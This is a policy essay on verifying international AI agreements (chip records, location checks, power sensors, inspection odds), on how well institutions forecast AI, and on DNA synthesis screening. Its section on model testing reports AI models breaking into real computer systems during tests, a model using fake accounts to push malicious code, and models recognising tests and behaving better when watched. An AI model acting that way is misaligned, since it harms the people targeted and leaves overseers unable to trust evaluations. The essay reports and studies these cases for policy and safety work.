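Every verification method has gaps, so most proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, but expect that violators could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Export control specialists add chip records, location checks and inspections.

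Three other reports estimate how long it would take to put verification in place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) selects methods that the United States could introduce in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates how long each method would take. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges which agreements governments could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

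| Layer | State in late 2026 | Estimated time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Partly in use for exports | About a year for fuller checks (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Location checks | Prototype, with a commercial version in development | 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart), or about a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| On-chip features | Basic security exists, verification is a design | Within five years (Harack and colleagues) |
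| Network taps | Design | Within five years (Harack and colleagues) |
| Power sensors | Prototype on one chip | Within five years (Harack and colleagues) |
| Inspections | In use for exports | Available now |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Exists | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |

The five-year figure is for verifying rules about what data centres compute, which Harack and colleagues think can't be done today. One scheme they outline would put special monitoring hardware in data centres and run confidential tests in a separate data centre that both sides had vetted. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and developers who can train one model across many small sites. But the five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, so the wait has not shortened just because 17 months have passed since publication.

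### Chip records and location checks

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Finding where the chips are is harder, and Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house only about 15% of them, although it was looking only for large ones.

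New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. The United States already collects some of this information. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, exporters seeking certain licences must have an independent laboratory test every shipment, and must list remote users in China and seven other places. However, Avellar and Grunewald rate export documents as a low-effectiveness check, because smugglers can forge them and chips may pass through several resellers.

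Location checks test whether a chip is at its recorded location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the chip's location to a region, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

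Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A bill requiring location checks on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The method can't track chips in transit, because they have to be running to respond, and a capable opponent could interfere with the timing. It also doesn't show who is using the chip.

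### Measuring what the chips do

Many chips can already confirm that they are running approved basic software. Verification would require much more, such as a record of a training run that inspectors could check by repeating parts of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such proofs of training as still needing research and development, along with a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside each chip and record its work. Another proposal would make chips slow down or stop unless a regulator kept renewing their licence, but nobody has built a prototype. Rival governments would also have to trust the chips, and they may suspect that the country that designed them built in a backdoor.

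Devices outside the chip avoid part of that problem, because both sides can help design and inspect them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results. The device would make it harder to get the products of a secret training run out of the building, but detecting the run directly would require additional taps on the connections between chips.

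Power sensors are further along. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports an experiment in which a probe measured the current flowing into one Nvidia chip. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was doing permitted work (answering users' requests or sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. It learned without examples of cheating, so it didn't depend on guesses about how an operator might cheat. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of AI training, some only five seconds long, among the permitted work. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

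The results are impressive, but the test was small. The model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the deception in response to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, and the monitor can miss hidden training if the operator corrupts that recording.

### Inspections and the arithmetic of chance

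Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive and intrusive, and it can miss violations. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors dummy servers with serial numbers copied from the real ones. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret nuclear weapons programme.

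Inspectors don't have to visit every site to have a good chance of finding a violation. Suppose that three sites are breaking the rules and inspectors visit a random 20% of all sites. Each of the three has an 80% chance of escaping a visit, so the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%.

Inspecting a new random sample of sites in a second year raises the chance of detection from 49% to 74%. To reach 95% in a single year, inspectors would have to visit about 63% of sites. If a visit exposes a violation only half the time, perhaps because of dummy servers, the original 49% drops to 27%.

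Whether 49% is enough depends on the stakes. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which cheating pays when

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 49% chance of discovery is slightly too low to deter a government. If the government believes a secret model would be worth nine times the penalty, inspectors need at least a 90% chance of discovering it.

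The formula also shows why splitting a violation across more sites can make it easier to detect. Parshall considers a large training run of 10²⁶ operations, split into groups of 16 chips whose power use is hidden within that of larger American businesses. Completing the run in two years would take about 130 sites. About 235,000 businesses use enough power to hide a group, but visiting about 2.3% of them in that time would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one group. That is fewer than 3,000 inspections a year, compared with about 30,000 by the US workplace safety agency. A run a tenth as large would need only about 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

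Parshall assumes that every visit to a guilty site finds the chips and that inspectors can trust the electricity meters. The second assumption is reasonable for an American agency looking for private cheats in the United States. It is much less reasonable for American inspectors in China, or Chinese inspectors in the United States, because the government they suspect could control the meter data.

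### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Human sources need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but think their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks that year is 63% with 100 people and about 10% with ten. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent, because a government that punishes leakers can silence all of them at once.

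Secret data centres need electricians and technicians as well as researchers, so a large violation is hard to confine to ten people. Intelligence agencies can look for these workers, and for unusual buildings, without the other government's permission. But the evidence may be difficult to use, because an agency that can't reveal its source may convince only its own president.

### Smuggling and the November 2026 rule

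American export controls partly test these methods, since the government is already trying to learn who has advanced chips and who is using them. The results so far are poor. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling.

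In written testimony, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. Huang also expressed the belief that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. How many chips have reached China is still unanswered, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

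A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, released a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other places.

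Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

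The rule fills a legal gap but creates a verification problem. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass every location check even while a Chinese customer used it. To enforce the threshold, BIS has to rely mostly on companies that profit from the sales to learn who the customers are and who ultimately owns them. Its resources are limited, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would fully make up the shortfall.

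### What nuclear test detection shows about delay

Governments have waited for verification technology before. A complete ban on nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, 38 years after scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to decide whether such a ban could be verified. After seven weeks, they agreed that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could verify one. Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect, but underground tests were harder because their tremors resemble earthquakes. The experts thought the network could identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

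| Period | Approximate size of underground test that monitors could identify | Treaty limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 5 kilotons in the Geneva plan, revised to 20 in 1959 | None |
| 1960s | 10–20 kilotons by the end of the decade | 1963 treaty bans all tests except those underground |
| 1970s | Several kilotons | 1974 treaty sets a limit of 150 kilotons |
| 1980s | 10 kilotons even if the tester tried to muffle the blast, less with stations inside the Soviet Union | 150 kilotons |
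| 1990s | 1 kiloton anywhere, as the design goal | 1996 treaty bans all tests |

The figures are rough, since they depend on the rock and on the tester's efforts to hide the explosion, but they show which obstacles mattered at each stage. The early difficulty was partly technical. New American data showed within months that the Geneva network would fail to distinguish far more earthquakes from explosions than the experts had thought, and a theorist at RAND calculated that a blast in a large cavity would be much harder to detect. Every suspicious tremor might require an inspection on Soviet soil. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. When the two governments dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, they and Britain completed a treaty in under two weeks.

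After that, the delay was mostly political. The 1974 limit was more than ten times the size of the smallest explosion that seismologists could identify, so limits on detection can't explain why it was so high. Both governments wanted to keep testing new weapons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration held that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence, and better seismometers could not have changed that. Negotiators completed the full ban only after the Cold War ended. It is still not legally in force, because several countries, including the United States, have not ratified it.

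When politicians were ready to limit nuclear testing, the available verification technology helped determine what they could ban, though better technology did not produce a treaty by itself. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the superpowers could not agree on how to verify a ban on them, and they went on to carry out more than a thousand. If an AI crisis made governments willing to accept limits, they would likewise have to rely on the verification technology available at the time.

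### Indicators, and a target that shrinks

The AI counterpart of the kiloton threshold is the smallest undeclared cluster of chips that a scheme would find. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, mainly because satellites can recognise the cooling equipment such a cluster needs. That number rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. Parshall thinks inspectors with trusted electricity meters could usually spot as few as 16 chips if those chips had their own meter. Any published figure should therefore state who is looking and whether the owner is hiding the cluster.

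Verifying proposed treaties would require detecting groups of far fewer than 10,000 chips. The strictest limit Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10²⁴ operations for a training run. At the speed Parshall assumes, 10,000 H100s would exceed that limit in about a day and a half.

The false alarm rate is another useful indicator because it determines how many inspections an agreement needs, as earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests did in the 1963 test ban talks. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Large training runs use many chips at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised them together. Researchers would have to measure how often false alarms coincide in this way in a working data centre.

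Verification technology is improving in absolute terms. The easiest indicator to follow is time to deployment. For location checks, the estimate dropped from 2–4 years in 2025 to about one year in 2026. The drop is only loose evidence of progress because the two reports had different purposes, but the prototype and Nvidia's work are further evidence.

The amount of computing power that AI verification must detect is also shrinking. A 5-kiloton nuclear explosion was no easier to produce secretly in 1996 than in 1958, at least for a country that already had the bomb. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability, currently by about a factor of three each year in the figures Parshall uses. If that continues for the five years that Harack and colleagues allow, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 40. Under an agreement that also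 restrained research, the yearly factor would be 1.5 in Parshall's figures, so the same capability would take about 1,300 chips.

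## How well institutions forecast and learn

Inspectors who find a hidden cluster of chips achieve little unless a government believes their evidence and acts on it. Whether it does depends partly on its institutional epistemics, meaning how well its institutions get information, forecast, agree on facts, and then change course. Researchers can measure these four steps separately. The delay between an event and its discovery indicates how well institutions get information. Researchers can grade the accuracy of forecasts with scoring rules, and use surveys to find how far apart different groups' estimates are. They can also time how long institutions take to change course, from the arrival of the evidence to the decision.

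### What outsiders can see of the strongest models

Most public indicators of AI progress, including prices and benchmark scores, come from released models, which do not include the strongest ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies have struggled to make safe enough to release. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think training should stop. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

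The importance of the delay between developing a model and releasing it depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from outsiders misusing the model, the delay is warning time, but only for the company. A government that needs nine months to prepare, and first learns of a capability when a company releases a model it has had for six months, could already have done two-thirds of the work. If the danger comes from the company's own use of the model, institutions face new demands before outsiders can measure anything. If companies stopped releasing their best models, public benchmark scores would level off while AI kept advancing. An index that used those scores to measure the demands on institutions would then show relative readiness improving.

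Companies disclose some information about models they have not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how it covers these models. Evaluators now working inside the laboratories can see more than the public can.

A company can be slow to learn what its own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026. It came to light at least six months later, in August, and only because staff gathering transcripts for METR, an outside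 evaluator, found some that the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### When a model can recognise a test

Governments and companies judge models largely by testing them, and the results are a good guide only if models behave the same way in real use. That assumption has become less reliable. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

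One reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report how much those choices changed or in which direction. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

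A small experiment shows what this can do to a safety score. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 worked on a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. After peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the numbers are useful for an illustration. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 7% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 34% of all others. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is

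0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 34% = 28.6%.

If a later version recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate drops to 12.4%, even though its behaviour in real use has not improved.

Evaluators can't correct safety test scores simply by marking them all down, because some are already too low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar ones in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the score in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The models that most often misidentified the purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A test score can therefore be too high or too low, depending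 on the purpose the model infers.

This uncertainty already divides well-informed organisations. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the improvement. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, the model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence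 even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### How forecasters did on AI

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

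In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
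| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these give the superforecasters an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so this was largely one mistake counted four times. The same forecasters expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so the mistake didn't reflect general caution about technology.

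Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members did no better than formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Accuracy also was not clearly related to people's estimates of existential risk, so a government can't yet use these track records to decide whose warnings about AI to believe.

Forecasters have since come to expect AGI sooner. According to Hadshar, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 21% chance that he would by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results from April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with 2047 as the midpoint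 for its arrival if it comes. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047, about twice the earlier figure for 2050, though the comparison is rough because the panel used its own, demanding definition of AGI. The median expert's dates were slightly later, with 2050 as the midpoint.

Even recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The panel estimated the length of software task that the best AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

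Mathematics is a starker case. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at only 5%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, arrived within months.

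Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey predictions from 421 people who follow AI closely with what happened. The respondents predicted benchmark results more accurately than revenue or risk ratings. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected the leading companies' combined yearly revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Institutions preparing for AI need forecasts of effects like these more than forecasts of test scores, but there is less data to base them on.

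### AI forecasters against people

AI systems now make forecasts, and their accuracy has improved quickly. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* about nine months later, in July 2026.

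Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The company notes that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier trials had shown that teams beat individuals. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the old baseline becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench gave the models prediction-market prices for some questions, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had clearly beaten the market price. They include the superforecasters' median, so parity on these questions could mean that people and models are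 equally good at staying close to the market.

In live contests, people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old baseline. Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

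| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. So the best AI systems are about level with the best people on ordinary questions, even if ForecastBench is set aside.

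Governments mostly need answers to harder, conditional questions, such as how much a rule requiring tests before release would reduce the chance of a serious incident. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts can also misstate a rule's effect. Governments tend to adopt strict rules when they are already worried, so incidents might be more common in the futures with the rule even if the rule prevents some. To study this, the institute has AI systems forecast the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

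### Whether people share the facts

Forecasts and test results influence policy only if enough people accept them. For advanced AI, the main attempt to give governments a shared account of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help write. It sets out the evidence and the disagreements without recommending policies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. Dozens of governments back the second edition, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, declined to.

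Trust in the institutions that would deliver such findings has fallen over the long run, at least in the United States, which has the best records. In 1958, 73% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. In September 2025, the Pew Research Center found that only 17% did. Confidence in scientists is much higher, but it dropped from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023 and has recovered only slightly. The share of Americans who agree that most people can be trusted, a form of trust associated with fewer COVID-19 infections, fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Trust is an imperfect indicator of how well a society forms accurate beliefs, since people can trust an institution that is wrong. But a government that few people believe will find it harder to convince the public of an accurate warning.

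Americans agree about AI more than they do about most subjects. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties. But in late 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, below the 2% that the forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis had expected.

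The gap between different groups' answers to the same factual question is a better indicator than opinion polls, which mix beliefs about facts with hopes and values. Researchers can track one such gap using the institute's panel. Its members predict the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

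| Average prediction for 2040 | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that people who follow AI closely are converging while the public lags further behind. If that continues, politicians may find it hard to win support for preparations that experts consider urgent.

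### Evidence that changed a decision

Institutions sometimes change course quickly. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of this work by 1 October, less than two months after disclosing the incident. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security.

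On 16 March 2020, scientists at Imperial College London estimated that Britain's approach of slowing the COVID-19 epidemic without suppressing it would lead to about 250,000 deaths. This evidence changed the policy, and the government ordered a lockdown a week later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since cited modelling which suggests that a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

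A collection of cases in which institutions acted on warnings would make them look better than they are, because institutions rarely announce that they ignored a warning. A fairer approach is to start with a list of warnings and count how many led to action. By this measure, British officials did badly after Exercise Cygnus, completing work on 8 of its 22 lessons in more than three and a half years.

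How much an institution must give up to act on evidence also matters. AISI gave up a few weeks of testing, while an AI company that slowed its research might lose its lead. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI publicly doubted that the industry had solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI thereby acknowledged the evidence, but its statement does not by itself commit anyone to a slower pace. Employees at several frontier companies told Mills that they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety.

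### Whether AI tools will help

AI could also improve how institutions reason. *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, published by the research nonprofit Forethought, summarises a proposal by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt to speed up the development of AI tools that improve people's judgement and help groups find shared goals. They think developers could build these tools sooner by collecting the right data, making adoption easier and reserving computing power for the work, and that even a small speed-up could be decisive. In 2026 Forethought followed this with design sketches of specific tools, including notes that add missing context to anything people read online, records of how reliable a source has been, and systems that trace a claim back to its origin.

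Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer almost at once, so a ministry could ask for hundreds of probabilities before a decision and ask again every morning.

A capable model can still be unreliable on simple facts. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the American midterm elections, and 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), the error rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the ordinary website. Election offices publish the correct answers to these questions. Errors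 would be harder to catch on a question with no published answer, such as whether a new model is safe.

Relying on many AI systems at once may not fix this. Taking the median of many people's forecasts made them considerably more accurate in the 2022 tournament. But in the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. Weak bots probably explain much of the difference. Bots built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Institutions that all consulted those models could likewise agree and all be wrong. AI forecasters that depend on market prices will also become less accurate if people stop betting because the AI forecasts seem good enough.

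A government could test an AI forecaster on its own staff by giving it to a random half of its analysts. All the analysts would estimate the same few hundred probabilities, including some that depend on a policy decision, and the government would publish both groups' Brier scores a year later.

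## Biosecurity against engineered outbreaks

Much of biosecurity is easier to measure than forecasting skill or trust because it consists of things people can count, such as masks in a warehouse or the days a laboratory takes to identify a virus. Natural outbreaks test the defences every year, so researchers can learn whether the defences work without waiting for an attack. They can also compare readiness directly with demand, because the time a vaccine takes to develop and the time an outbreak takes to double are both measured in days.

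Many scores in the Global Health Security Index measure plans and capacities. For an engineered outbreak, indicators are more useful if they measure performance at each step of the defence: keeping dangerous materials from people who would misuse them, detecting an outbreak, and limiting its spread.

### Prevention: who screens DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a review of more than 200 points at which governments could obstruct a biological attack, of which the sale of custom DNA looked the most promising. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the essay.

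The obvious indicator is the share of gene synthesis orders that companies screen, but nobody knows that share. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, has long claimed that its members hold about 80% of the world market. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) traces that figure to 2009 and finds that nobody has verified it. Five large members together earn 45–50% of the world's gene synthesis revenue. But of 1,000 suppliers on a recent global map, only 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. There is little information about the rest.

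Known coverage is therefore about half by revenue and 7% by number of companies. The second figure is crude, but it matters because someone with bad intentions can choose which supplier to use.

A rough calculation shows how protection depends on the share of suppliers that screen orders. Suppose that a supplier who screens catches 90% of dangerous orders, that half of the catches lead to an arrest, and that anyone still free tries again with another supplier picked at random. The buyer eventually succeeds about 90% of the time if 20% of suppliers screen, 71% if half do, 44% if 80% do, and 18% if all do. Without arrests, screening would only delay a persistent buyer. In the Institute for Progress essay's fuller model, which includes deterrence, raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, and protection improves quickly only above 50–60%. The essay calls for more than 80% of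 suppliers to screen by 2030.

Voluntary screening is unlikely to be enough, because suppliers pay for checks that benefit everyone else. The law has only begun to change this.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want their business |
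| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Nobody |
| European Union | Proposal of December 2025, not yet law | Nobody |

The US government published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, and the Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal research funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) records that an executive order revoked this requirement in mid-2025. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

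Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and the software they use, instead of letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the policy, cites the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. NIST is also the parent agency of the underfunded American centre for testing AI.

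The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a future president could revoke it. In RAND's European model, a rule tied to research funding, like the American one, would produce net benefits of about €1.1 billion a year in the EU, while a rule covering everyone would produce about €4.6 billion. These figures rest on guesses about very rare disasters, and Sentinel Bio helped to fund the study, so the comparison between the two rules is more useful than either total.

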